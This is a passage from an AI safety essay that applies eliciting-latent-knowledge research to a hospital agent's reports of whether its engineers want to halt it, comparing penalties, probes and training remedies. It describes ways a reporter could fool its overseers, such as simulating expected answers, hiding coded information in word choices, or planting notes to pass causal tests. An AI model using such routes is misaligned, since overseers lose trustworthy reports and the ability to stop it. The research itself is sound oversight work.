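Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. An engineer who wants a halt and pursues it fairly sensibly behaves the same as one who wants the job to continue but consistently works against that wish. The two descriptions are about equally complex, because reversing both what she wants and whether she works for or against it turns one into the other. One of the simplest descriptions is that she only wants to do whatever she does. If that were right, she would have wanted to tick "no", and no label could be a mistake.

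Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits the observed behavior. Their claims about simplicity are only partly formal, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They propose adding "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. The hospital might assume that an answer given in private counts for more than one given to a manager, and a considered answer for more than one given in a panic. What counts as a labeling error would then depend partly on how the hospital had defined a wish.

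### A dictionary that makes every label true

The theorems assume that "Do the engineers want a halt?" refers to *W*. Even that assumption is open to an objection from logic. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, a kind of dictionary that assigns each word to something. The same sentences can be true under many interpretations. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, has at least one interpretation that makes them all true, so sentences only need to be consistent to be true under some interpretation.

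A reporter trained on labels has to learn a mapping between human words and the predictor's internal state. Two people translating between their languages can each correct the other's mistakes, but here only the human side provides feedback. Training will therefore favor whichever mapping makes the most labels true. In the vault, it might assign "diamond" to the predictor's representation of something else that happened to be present in the same training examples. At the hospital, it might assign "the engineers want a halt" to the predictor's representation of which answer they will tick.

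A reporter with that dictionary would be honest in an odd sense, because it would accurately report what the predictor believes about whatever "want" now refers to. It would also be an answer simulator. The definition of honesty doesn't exclude it, because the definition applies only after someone has fixed which variable the question is about.

More varied training data would eliminate many bad dictionaries. Few things in the world match each other perfectly, so a dictionary that confuses diamonds with something else will probably make a mistake eventually. Gödel's theorem also doesn't show that a strange dictionary would be simple, or that training would find it. The argument that training will choose one is about what is likely, and nobody has proved it.

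The objection is stronger for "want" than for "diamond", because some of the rival dictionaries are reasonable. "She wants the agent to stop" could mean at least three things:

- She would say so if someone asked.
- She would stop it herself if she were alone at the control panel.
- She would be relieved if it stopped.

All three readings are true of an engineer who has just sent an order to halt. On the night of the polite reply, she would say "carry on" but would stop the job if she were alone. At the end of a long shift, she might neither ask for a halt nor order one, yet be relieved if the job stopped and she could go home. Each reading is defensible in ordinary English, so the designer can't say that a reporter that uses the wrong one is misusing the word. The labelers' instructions would have to specify a reading, and the training set would need to include nights on which the readings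 give different answers.

### Information that the labels leave out

Each of these results depends on the information available to the training method, and more information could change the outcome. None of them shows that it is impossible to elicit what the agent believes about its operators' wish to stop it.

| Claim | Status | What could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A capable agent copies predictable mistakes in the labels | Proved, if its answers don't affect the labels | Information about how the labels go wrong |
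| Perfect training labels may still produce a simulator | Proved, if the training method is indifferent between capable agents | Evidence from inside the agent, or a known preference of the training method |
| Behavior can't separate wishes from errors | Proved without a preference for simplicity, argued with one | Assumptions about how people make mistakes |
| An honest translator may adopt a convenient meaning of "want" | Argued | Evidence of what the predictor's internal features respond to and affect |

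*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tested giving a language model information about how its labels go wrong. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The training reward was flawed because the model also earned reward for agreeing with wrong answers, sometimes more than for correcting them. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a kind that did not appear in training. The model then accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

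That is a large improvement but not a guarantee. The researchers trained the model nine times with different random seeds, and in three runs it remained as inclined to agree as before. A hospital could copy the method by recording who would read each form, then later asking the reporter for the answer the engineers would give if nobody were going to read the form. The reporter would have to apply what it had learned to a form with no reader, which it had never encountered, and the addition experiment suggests that this sometimes fails even on a very easy task.

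Knowing what the labelers believed could help with the informed wish. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand that hovers in front of a ball. On video the hand seems to be holding the ball, so people approve. If the designers know that people believe the hand has grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as approval of grasping, not hovering.

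In their model, a person's rating is the sum of the features she thinks are present, each multiplied by how much she likes it. Suppose an engineer gives −5 to a night when she believes the job lost one batch of records and caused an hour's delay. The designer can't tell from that rating alone how much she minds each problem. If she gives −1 to a night when she believes there was only the delay, a lost batch must be worth −4. On the night of the hidden fault she sees nothing wrong and gives 0, but the designer can work out that she would give −4 if she knew about a lost batch. An honest report of her current wish would not contain this information.

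Lang and Forré prove that the uncertainty disappears if every combination of features that can really occur can be made by adding and scaling the combinations the evaluator believes in. If the engineer always thought that losses and delays came together, no number of ratings would separate them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that feedback from people who see only part of a situation sometimes determines what they value and sometimes leaves an ambiguity that can't be removed, even if the designers know exactly what those people saw. The method is also hard to apply because, as Lang and Forré point out, nobody has a full list of the features a person cares about, and people may not have full access to their own values.

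The designers could also use labels based on information that the person being simulated lacks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a way to train an honest second persona into a language model. The outside model that writes the persona's training examples is shown two sets of instructions, one biased and one unbiased, and told which set produced each response. If the outside model saw only the response, the persona could succeed by predicting what an outside reviewer would write.

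The hospital could run an equivalent test one night on a copy of the database. The designer would plant an alarming fault, make sure that an engineer saw it, and label the episode "wants a halt" without asking her. The label would not depend on what she was willing to admit, but it would depend on the designer's assumption that anyone who saw the fault would want to stop the job, so a reporter could do well by detecting planted faults. To expose that shortcut, the hospital would need some nights on which an engineer saw the fault and, for reasons of her own, was happy to let the job run.

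## Do the proposed remedies still work when the fact sought is a mental state?

The theorems about labels leave room for a training method that favors the direct translator for some other reason. Christiano and colleagues looked for one by adding a regularizer, a penalty on some feature of the reporter other than its answers. Training then minimizes

labeling loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If two reporters match every label, the one with the smaller penalty wins. Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for more ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but it had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposal.

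These counterexamples show only that a remedy can fail, not that it usually does. Nobody designed these remedies for facts about people's minds, so applying them to the hospital takes some extrapolation. Two differences from the vault matter most. The hospital's agent already contains a detailed model of the engineers, which weakens any remedy that relies on simulation being resource-intensive, because a simulator can reuse that model. But a wish causes behavior that people understand well, and this strengthens remedies that test what a reporter's answer is connected to.

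### Making the simulator pay for its model of people

A penalty on complexity favors the translator if its dictionary is simpler than the simulator's model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues also consider training a separate reporter for a single question. A translator would then need only a small part of the dictionary, while a simulator would still need its whole model of how people reason. This would suit the hospital, whose designer has only one question.

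The counterexample to the complexity penalty, as in the Game of Life, is a predictor so large that translating its concepts into human ones takes a longer description than a model of a person. If the predictor works with physical fields, the translator may have to go through atoms, molecules and solid objects before it can count the people in a room. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model of a person takes 50,000 bits to describe. The penalty would select a translator that takes 10,000 bits, but not one that takes 200,000.

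An answer simulator at the hospital can reuse the predictor's model of the engineers, and the instructions for doing so might take only 300 bits. A translator might take 200 bits if the predictor represents the wish in one place, or 5,000 if the wish is spread over many features. Since the simulator doesn't need its own model of a person, which of the two is shorter depends on details of the predictor that the designer doesn't know. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* argues more generally that predicting people's answers is especially natural to learn when an AI's task already requires predicting people.

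An observer simulator might not need its own model of an onlooker, because it could adapt part of the agent's predictor. The agent has no reason to forecast an outsider, but it does have to model each engineer as an onlooker to the other. On the night of the polite reply, each wrongly thinks the other is keen to finish, and the agent has to represent that mistake to predict that both will write "carry on".

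The designer could try to stop the reporter from borrowing the predictor's model of people, but the reporter could still learn to model people by itself, and that might be simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge. Walling off the predictor's model of people would also leave the diamond's location readable in the vault case, but in the hospital case it would hide the engineers' wish, which is part of that model.

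A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out, while a simulator has to reason through the case as a person would. Christiano and colleagues object that this reasoning may be too easy in the training examples for the difference in computation time to matter. Very hard examples may not help either, since both the translator and the simulator would fail on an encrypted message, for example. They could not rule out that some set of examples would give the translator a lasting advantage.

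To forecast the engineers' next message, the agent probably has to work out whether they want to stop it, but it doesn't need to forecast their reply to a question that nobody asks. If reading a stored value takes 1 unit of computation and forecasting a reply takes 100, the translator incurs a much smaller penalty, provided the penalty counts the predictor's extra computation. The answer simulator could avoid most of this computation with a shortcut, such as reading a feature that means "about to order a halt", which would match the labels on most nights.

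Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. This would count against a vault simulator, which needs only the predicted video and so works with any predictor that produces one. A translator depends on exact details of one predictor. For example, it might check whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would mean nothing in a different predictor. The idea is that an account of how human concepts map onto a predictor also describes much of the predictor, which offsets the translator's complexity.

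Their counterexample is a simulator that checks a few details of the predictor and gives nonsensical answers if they are not as expected. Such a simulator works with only one predictor, and the check is easy to add if the predictor is simple to describe, like a few physical laws applied to a huge number of atoms. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of joint work with Paul Christiano on a related scheme, also reports many problems and fixes for some of them.

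An answer simulator at the hospital would not need the trick, because it depends on the details of the predictor's model of the engineers about as much as a translator does. Christiano and colleagues say that where a predictor contains people, simulation describes that part just as well as translation does, so the translator's advantage has to come from the rest of the predictor. Hardly any of the rest is relevant to a question about a wish.

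The Alignment Research Center also considered training a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors, with a penalty on the change from each reporter to the next. The simplest predictor might get a translator, and adjusting that translator for the next predictor might then be a smaller change than replacing it. This fails if the predictor acquires a second way of making forecasts, because the translator then needs a whole new part, and adding a simulator may be a smaller change. An agent that forecasts people could easily develop this way. It might start by tracking moods and later learn that three backup requests usually come before a halt order. Its reporter could end up reading the wish on some nights and simulating an answer on others.

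### Reading the wish before its effects

In the vault example, a simulator has to read the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, while a translator can read earlier results, such as the robber leaving with the diamond. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing a reporter for the computation needed to produce everything it reads. They would also penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the earliest inputs and redo the predictor's work.

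The counterexample is a robber who will steal the diamond only after making sure nobody can find out. Once the camera is showing a false picture, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undetermined. A reporter that answers "safe" at this point receives a smaller penalty than one that waits until the outcome is determined.

A wish comes before the behavior that reveals it, so the penalty should work well against an observer simulator. But the wish comes after whatever the engineers have seen, and some influences on their reply may come earlier still. Suppose the engineers never admit to doubts when their manager is in the thread:

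| Time | Event | Reporter that can now answer |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 pm | The manager joins the thread | Answer simulator, because the engineers will say "carry on" whatever happens |
| 1:00 am | The dashboard shows many failed records | A reporter with the crude rule that anyone who sees this wants a halt |
| 1:01 am | The engineers want a halt | Direct translator |
| 1:05 am | Their messages get shorter | None of the others |
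| 1:10 am | The onlooker reads the messages | Observer simulator |

The penalty favors the answer simulator on this night for the same reason that it favors the bad reporter in the robber example. On nights without the manager, the reply depends on the wish, so the translator can answer sooner than the simulator. The crude rule would be wrong whenever an engineer saw the failed records and was happy to continue. Training on enough such nights can eliminate the crude rule, but not the answer simulator, because the labels are the engineers' answers.

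The agent may also work things out in a different order from the one in which they happen. Abram Demski explains in *ELK Thought Dump* that a system reasoning about the past from new evidence computes causes after their effects. On the night of the blocked order, the agent learns what the engineers want from their failed logins, while the observer's evidence is a cheerful message from two hours earlier. A penalty on late results would then favor the observer simulator.

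Some contestants proposed limiting how much of the predictor the reporter can read. The objections to this are much the same when the fact sought is the operators' wish to stop the AI. If the reporter chooses what to read, the robber counterexample applies again. A fixed selection fails if the predictor stores its conclusions in a list with no regular order, since nobody can tell in advance where a given fact will be. A random selection fails if a simulator needs less information than a translator, because any selection that is enough for the translator will probably be enough for the simulator too.

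### Hiding what people think

A simulator contains a model of a person, so several contestants proposed searching the reporter for such a model. Calvin McCarter's proposal, which received an honorable mention, aimed to give the reporter "mind-blindness". The designers would train a separate model to predict what people believe. A detector would then try to infer that model's internal activity from the reporter's, and training would penalize the reporter whenever the detector succeeded. The reporter could not avoid the penalty just by predicting people's beliefs badly, because the detector examines its internal state.

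The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a scrambled simulator. Many people think a program can in principle be scrambled so thoroughly that it is useful only for its original purpose, and simpler scrambling would be enough here. A scrambled simulator could still be simpler and faster than a translator.

Even without scrambling, mind-blindness is a strange thing to ask of a reporter whose job is to report what is in someone's mind. Suppose the engineers want a halt in 20% of episodes. When they do, they would say so 90% of the time, and otherwise they would never say so. The uncertainty about their reply, measured in bits, is 0.68. Someone who knows their wish has only 0.09 bits of uncertainty left. An honest report of the wish therefore gives away

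(0.68 − 0.09) / 0.68 ≈ 86%

of the information about what they will say. A penalty that removed all of this information would make an honest report impossible.

Honest reports about a diamond also help to predict what people believe, at least in easy cases. The Alignment Research Center suggests judging the detector partly on cases where people are unsure. In those cases, knowing where the diamond is may do little to help predict what they believe. But knowing what the engineers wish still helps a lot to predict what they will say and do, even if an onlooker is unsure of that wish.

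A mild penalty might not rule out the translator, because a yes or no reveals little about the internal activity of a large model of people. The detector would do much better with a reporter that contained its own such model. But an answer simulator can use the predictor's model of people and pass on only a yes or no, so the detector would get no more information from it than from a translator.

The designer could instead penalize the reporter only for what it reveals about the engineers' reply beyond what their wish would reveal. In the example, that is the remaining 0.09 bits, which might include whether the manager will read the form. This would not penalize the honest answer, but calculating the penalty requires episodes where someone already knows the engineers' wish. Private answers and planted faults could supply some of them. An honest report therefore loses information it needs if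 mind-blindness covers everything that helps predict the engineers, but not if it covers only what distorts their replies.

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize for a related proposal to compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it. The compressed state would have to support answers to a large set of questions but make the camera footage hard to reconstruct, so that the reporter could no longer work out what a person would conclude from the footage. The counterexample is a compressor that itself works out what a person would believe and stores that, which takes less space because it leaves out everything a person wouldn't understand. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether any system could do this efficiently enough.

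At the hospital, a summary could keep the wish and leave out the wording of the messages, which an observer simulator needs. But if the summary only has to support one yes-or-no question, the compressor can store the engineers' expected answer instead of their wish, since both take the same space. The vault's large set of questions made this substitution harder. The hospital's designer could also make it harder by adding questions about what the engineers have seen, what they fear, and what each would do alone.

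### Consistent stories and useful answers

Comparing a reporter's answers across many cases can expose a simulator whose individual answers all look reasonable. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will get the diamond unless the vault stops the theft, but the diamond will still appear safe if the vault tampers with its own camera. The predictor correctly predicts that a certain harmless-looking action leads to tampering 49% of the time and that the vault stops the robber 1% of the time. A person would give each outcome a 1% chance.

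After this action, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A simulator has to explain this as a person would, so it assigns 25% to tampering and 25% to a successful defense. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. The translator reports 49% and 1%. Someone who looked at many such cases could notice that the simulator treats two unrelated events as if one made the other less likely. Christiano and colleagues expect that a bad reporter could learn which checks people make and adjust its answers to pass them, perhaps with less computation than translating would take.

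An observer simulator at the hospital would behave the same way. If an onlooker could explain a run of backup requests by either a wish to halt or an upcoming audit, the simulator would treat the two as rival explanations. The check works less well against an answer simulator, because the engineers don't infer their own wish from their backup requests. The check could also penalize honest answers, since people do want different things on nights that look almost identical.

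Sam Marks's prize-winning proposal has the same weakness. In its example, a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The translator's answers hardly change across attempts, but the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", so Marks suggested penalizing sudden changes in a reporter's answers. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences, where the small change of adding "not" can greatly alter what it believes about the world. People's wishes can also change suddenly. An engineer may be content with 99 failed records and want a halt at 100, and a truthful reporter's answer would have to change just as suddenly.

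A simpler idea is to reward reporters for giving different answers about worlds that look the same to people. A vault simulator can't tell such worlds apart, but it can cheat to get the reward by using the predictor's state to pick at random among the possibilities a person would consider. An answer simulator can get the reward without cheating, because the engineers would answer differently on the night of the blocked order than on a quiet night, even though an onlooker would see the same thing on both.

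Many contestants proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that help another AI, for example by letting it guess the predictor's internal state. The simplest counterexample is a reporter that hides coded information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people are unsure about. If the designers prevent this, the reporter may still hide information in what it says about details the evidence doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

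Restricting the reporter to yes or no would leave little room for a code, and the designer could choose a task for which the wish is more useful than the reply. For example, the other AI might have to predict what each engineer would do when alone at the control panel. On the night of the polite reply, "yes, they want a halt" would help it do so, and a simulated "carry on" would mislead it. But the best single answer is a forecast of what the engineers will do, which may differ from what they want if hospital policy requires a halt. Rewarding a reporter for helping people instead would be riskier because, as the Alignment Research Center points out, a simulator's answers can be more useful to people than the truth, since they fit how people already think the world works.

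Another proposal has the predictor hand part of its work to a model of human reasoning, in the hope that this model will help only if given an honest description of the situation. But a false description could also work if it included a computer running whatever calculation the predictor needs. Ordinary human reasoning is much better at predicting engineers than at predicting transistors, so an honest description should be more useful at the hospital, though the false description remains possible.

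### "What if they had wanted it to stop?"

Demski's prize-winning proposal tests what a reporter's answers are connected to. The reporter must be able to make a given answer true by changing the predictor's state as little as possible. The designers then rerun the later parts of the predictor's computation and ask the reporter more questions without telling it what changed. People judge whether the new answers make sense together.

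In the vault, the designers could ask for a state in which the diamond is gone but the footage is the same. A simulator that saw only the footage would say the diamond was there, and the designers would know this was false because they had asked for it to be gone. *ELK Thought Dump* also gives a counterexample, in which the reporter leaves a note in the predictor saying what the designers asked for, then simulates a person who has read it. Demski thought the designers might be able to catch such a reporter because it would always look in the same place. The Alignment Research Center added that the note could be a much smaller change than the requested one, so the search for the smallest change would select it. It also doubted that anyone could make a precise change if a single answer depends on many scattered parts of the predictor.

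The hospital's designer could ask, on a quiet night, for the smallest change that makes the reporter answer that the engineers want a halt. The three reporters would change different things:

- The direct translator changes the wish. The predictor now forecasts backup requests, a postponed job and a visit to the control panel.
- The answer simulator changes the reply. The engineers go on working as before but say yes if anyone asks.
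- The observer simulator changes what the onlooker sees. The messages get shorter, but the engineers remain content.

People know what someone who wants a halt is likely to do, so they can judge which forecast makes sense. The forecast also comes from the predictor, not the reporter, so a note that only the reporter reads would not change it. This makes the test harder to cheat than in the vault, where the diamond's absence may have no visible effects.

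An answer simulator that works out the wish as a step toward predicting the reply could pass the test on a quiet night by changing the wish. The designer should therefore also run the test on a night when the manager is in the thread. Changing the wish alone would not produce a yes then, so the simulator would also have to remove the manager. A reporter could also pass by adding an alarming entry to the log the engineers have read, which would produce both the wish and the behavior. Asking what else had changed that night might reveal the manager's removal or the added entry.

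The test gives little evidence about the informed wish, which has no effect on the engineers' behavior while they remain uninformed. It also has to change the predictor's state, not the world. *ELK Thought Dump* describes someone who sees the first domino in a row fall and so knows that the last will fall. If a hidden hand held up the last domino, they would still expect it to fall, but that doesn't show they lacked knowledge in the ordinary case. Likewise, if something secretly removed only an engineer's wish for a halt, an agent that knew she had read an alarming log would still believe she wanted one. Demski therefore prefers to measure knowledge by how well reports match the facts across many cases.

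### Judges who know more

Having the engineers fill in the forms themselves already improves the labels, and the remaining remedies do the same. Christiano and colleagues also consider giving people AI assistants that help them understand the world better. Even if the assistants are honest, the predictor may learn things that would take far more computation to teach people. They compare an AI that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why, which could take much more computation to train.

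A still more ambitious method, *imitative generalization*, searches for the changes to a person's model of the world that would most improve that person's predictions. The person then adopts those changes and labels the data. The counterexample is a case in which the best model has no concept of a diamond, so the person can't use it to say where the diamond is.

This seems less of a danger for wishes, because descriptions such as "she wants it to stop" are already useful for predicting what people do. The agent's advantage over the onlooker may be mostly that it notices faint signs, which an assistant could point out. But an assistant, like the AI critic, could change what an engineer reports. If it tells her about the missing allergy entries before she fills in the form, she may report what she wants after learning about them. Her label would then describe her informed wish, but the designer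 would treat it as describing her current one.

Some contestants proposed using such a shift deliberately. The designers would train a model on the judgments of a series of evaluators, H(1), H(2), ..., H(*N*), each more careful or better informed than the last, hoping that it would learn to report the truth that the series approaches. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model may instead learn to imitate a later evaluator, H(*M*), who is better than any in the training data but still makes mistakes.

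This remedy suits the informed wish unusually well, because the informed wish is what a sufficiently informed operator would say she wanted, at least if she is candid and learning more doesn't distort her judgment. A perfect simulation of that operator would therefore report her wish correctly. But the model may still simulate an operator who knows too little. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and the first sign of the fault is in entry 900. The hospital collects the wishes of engineers who have read 100, 300 or 500 entries, and all of them want to continue. A model that imitates an engineer who has read 700 entries fits all these labels and misses the fault.

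For the current wish, adding information makes the labels less accurate. The series would have to make the engineers more candid while keeping their knowledge fixed. The forms could supply such a series if the engineers filled them out first for the manager, then for a colleague, then for an outsider. The model would then extrapolate to a form that nobody reads.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, from August 2026, is close to this in practice. In its addition experiment, the model earned 1 point for correcting a user's wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with it, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. Agreeing also earned 1 point on average, so only a model that read a description of the evaluator could tell when correcting would earn more points. In the final test, the model trained with accurate descriptions judged 73.8% of answers correctly, compared with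 51.5% for a model trained without descriptions and 48.4% for one trained with random descriptions.

In the paper's other experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on political texts written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each text favored one side, and the prompt named its viewpoint. They then gave the model 1,350 pairs of opposing requests and asked it to write from an "unbiased" viewpoint, which had never appeared in training. The model treated the two sides even-handedly in 64.8% of the pairs, compared with 49.8% without the viewpoint labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels.

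Before any of this training, the same model scored 82.0%, although it refused requests more often. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the damage done by the biased texts. An AI model did the grading and a related model wrote the training texts, so the researchers treat the result only as evidence of the effect's direction.

"Unbiased" lies between the four viewpoints in the training data, whereas an evaluator with no suggestibility lies outside the range. So does a form that nobody reads, since the hospital cannot collect one. The paper acknowledges that a model might treat a label as a clue to the real evaluation and discount a description it finds implausible. A reporter that had learned someone always reads the forms might then predict the usual guarded answer. The Alignment Research Center raised a similar objection to numbering the evaluators in its series, because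 a model might behave badly when given a number that could never have occurred in training.

Using simulated worlds would remove the need to ask anyone for the facts, because the designers know where every diamond is. The Alignment Research Center worries that realistic enough simulations are very hard to build, and that a reporter might translate honestly in a simulation but not in the real world. Language models can now easily play the engineers, and a designer can tell them what to want. But they may express the wish to stop the AI as an onlooker would expect, without the evasions and mixed feelings that make real engineers hard to read.

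### The remedies side by side

In practice, Christiano and colleagues would use more than one remedy. They would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A simulator reports what a person would think, so a warning that no person would have given probably comes from a more honest reporter. That reasoning is weaker for a wish, because an observer simulator can also raise a false alarm, for example when the engineers send short messages only because they are tired. If ten reporters each wrongly reported a wish to halt on 2% of quiet nights, independently of one another, at least one would raise a false alarm on about 18% of those nights.

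The table compares how each remedy does on the operators' current wish with how it does on the diamond.

| Remedy | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize complexity | Loses | An answer simulator can borrow the agent's model of the operators |
| Penalize computation time | Gains a little | The agent needs the wish for its forecasts, but not the reply to an unasked question |
| Penalize reporters that work with many predictors | Loses | A borrowed model ties the answer simulator to one predictor too |
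| Adapt a series of reporters | Unaffected | The agent may still acquire a second way of forecasting |
| Penalize late results | Mixed | The wish comes before behavior, but other causes of the reply may come before the wish |
| Limit what the reporter reads | Unaffected | A simulator may still need less information than a translator |
| Mind-blindness | Loses | The wish itself helps to predict what people will say |
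| Compress the predictor's state | Loses | With only one question, the expected reply takes no more space than the wish |
| Reward different answers about worlds that look alike | Loses | An answer simulator can already tell many of them apart |
| Penalize inconsistency or sudden changes | Loses | Real wishes can be inconsistent and change suddenly |
| Reward usefulness to another AI | Gains | The designer can choose a task for which the wish is more useful than the reply |
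| Lend work to a model of human reasoning | Gains a little | Human reasoning is good at predicting people |
| Causal interventions | Gains | People can check whether the forecast behavior fits the wish |
| Have the best-placed person write the labels | Gains | The operators know things about their wish that no onlooker can see |
| Give labelers AI assistants | Mixed | Assistants can point out faint signs, but they can also change the wish |
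| Extrapolate to better-informed judges | Loses | The series leads to the informed wish, for which the remedy gains |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | Gains | The designer can ask for the answer a more candid operator would give |
| Train in simulation | Mixed | Simulated people are cheap, but their wishes may be too easy to read |

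## What do experiments show about models' beliefs about what people want?

Many of the remedies depend on how a real model represents people. Some researchers look for these representations inside language models, while others observe what models do when someone tries to shut them down. Most of these experiments test how a model represents the beliefs of a character in a story, or whether it obeys, so they provide only indirect evidence of what a model believes an operator wants.

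### Speaking as Darwin

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads one fact from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. To make a truth probe, researchers run true and false statements through the model, record the activations, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups, which they can then use to score new statements. Because the probe uses activations rather than the model's answers, it could in principle reveal a belief that the answers leave out.

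In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes to test whether a model playing a character comes to believe what the character says. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement got 0 and the average true one got 1.

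Training the model on 300 answers in character made it play the part convincingly, but raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05. When someone replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," the model defended these beliefs only 14% of the time. A more thorough kind of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the beliefs 62% of the time. Training on narrow examples of harmful behavior, which can make a model behave badly in general, caused the largest change, raising the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28.

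An answer simulator answers as the engineers would, much as this model answers as Darwin would. The results for light training suggest that the agent may keep its own belief while giving the simulated answer, and that a probe might find that belief. The results for heavier training suggest leaving the predictor unchanged while training the reporter, because the training might otherwise alter the belief that the reporter is supposed to report.

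Even light role-play affected the probe's scores. When the model was in character, the scores of false statements that the character would have accepted fell less than those of equally false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. This happened for all 15 characters when a prompt alone assigned the role. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that a truth probe may respond to something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

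The researchers could distinguish Darwin's opinion from the model's because the aether does not exist, regardless of what Darwin thought. But no fact outside an engineer's mind determines whether she wants to stop the agent. To distinguish what she wants from what she would say she wants, an experiment needs cases in which the two differ.

### What Noor thinks is in the pitcher

Earlier work found separate representations of what a model takes to be true and what it takes a character to believe. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave the small open model Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories about misunderstandings. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only half the versions. They trained one set of probes to read what is in the pitcher and another to read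 what Noor thinks is in it.

The researchers trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could identify what was in the pitcher. Probes on most heads could not identify what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. Some heads carried both facts, so a probe on one of them could detect whether Noor was right.

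To find out whether the model used this information, Zhu and colleagues changed the activations and asked it what characters in the stories believed. When a character had missed the crucial event, the unaltered model answered correctly only 33% of the time. Pushing the activations toward "the character believes this, but it is false" raised that to 66%, while a push in a random direction had no effect. The targeted push also lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% on stories in which the character saw everything.

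The hospital agent has the harder task of inferring what is in people's minds from what they do. On such questions, the same push raised accuracy from 22% to 44% for characters with false beliefs, but lowered it from 91% to 61% for characters with true ones. Mistral-7B is far weaker than current models, so these scores are poor evidence of what a current agent could infer. But the experiment does show that a network can represent a person's belief separately from the facts and use it when answering.

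*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later extended the method to LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video. A probe could read the main character's belief from many of the model's attention heads, and some of these heads also carried the viewpoint of an all-knowing observer.

Neither study separates a direct translator from an answer simulator. Noor has no reason to lie, so "Noor thinks it is oat milk" and "Noor would say it is oat milk" are true in exactly the same stories. A probe trained on the first would be just as accurate if it had learned the second. The stories also state the character's wish, so the model never has to infer it. At the start of Noor's story, we read that she wants to make a good cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk.

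Researchers could also train a probe to predict something about the person using a model, instead of about a character. What the probe learned would again depend on the labels. If another model labeled each conversation by reading it, the probe would learn to predict an onlooker's guess, like the "private thoughts" that Gemini wrote for Naous and colleagues' simulated users. If the users supplied the labels, it would learn to predict their answers. If the label were whether the user ended the session within a minute, it would learn to predict that action.

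### When a search for knowledge finds Alice's opinion

An unsupervised method would avoid the problem of labels by not using any. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed one, called contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It relies on the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 100%. If a model assigns a 90% probability to cats being mammals, it should assign 10% to their not being mammals. The method feeds the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and fits a probe whose two probabilities obey the rule.

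Let *p* be the probe's probability that the "yes" version is true, and *n* its probability that the "no" version is true. Training minimizes

(*p* − (1 − *n*))² + (the smaller of *p* and *n*)²

The first part of the loss penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes probabilities near 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both has a loss of 1.45.

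In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that this rule doesn't single out knowledge. Take any property that each question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter *k*. A probe that gives 1 and 0 when the property is present, and 0 and 1 when it is absent, has zero loss. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so they ran experiments to see what training finds.

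In one experiment, researchers asked models whether movie reviews were positive or negative. They introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes mostly learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed". Many probes then learned which word was present, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

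In a subtler test, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion of the text in question. Earlier examples in the prompt showed her answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the probes trained with contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer.

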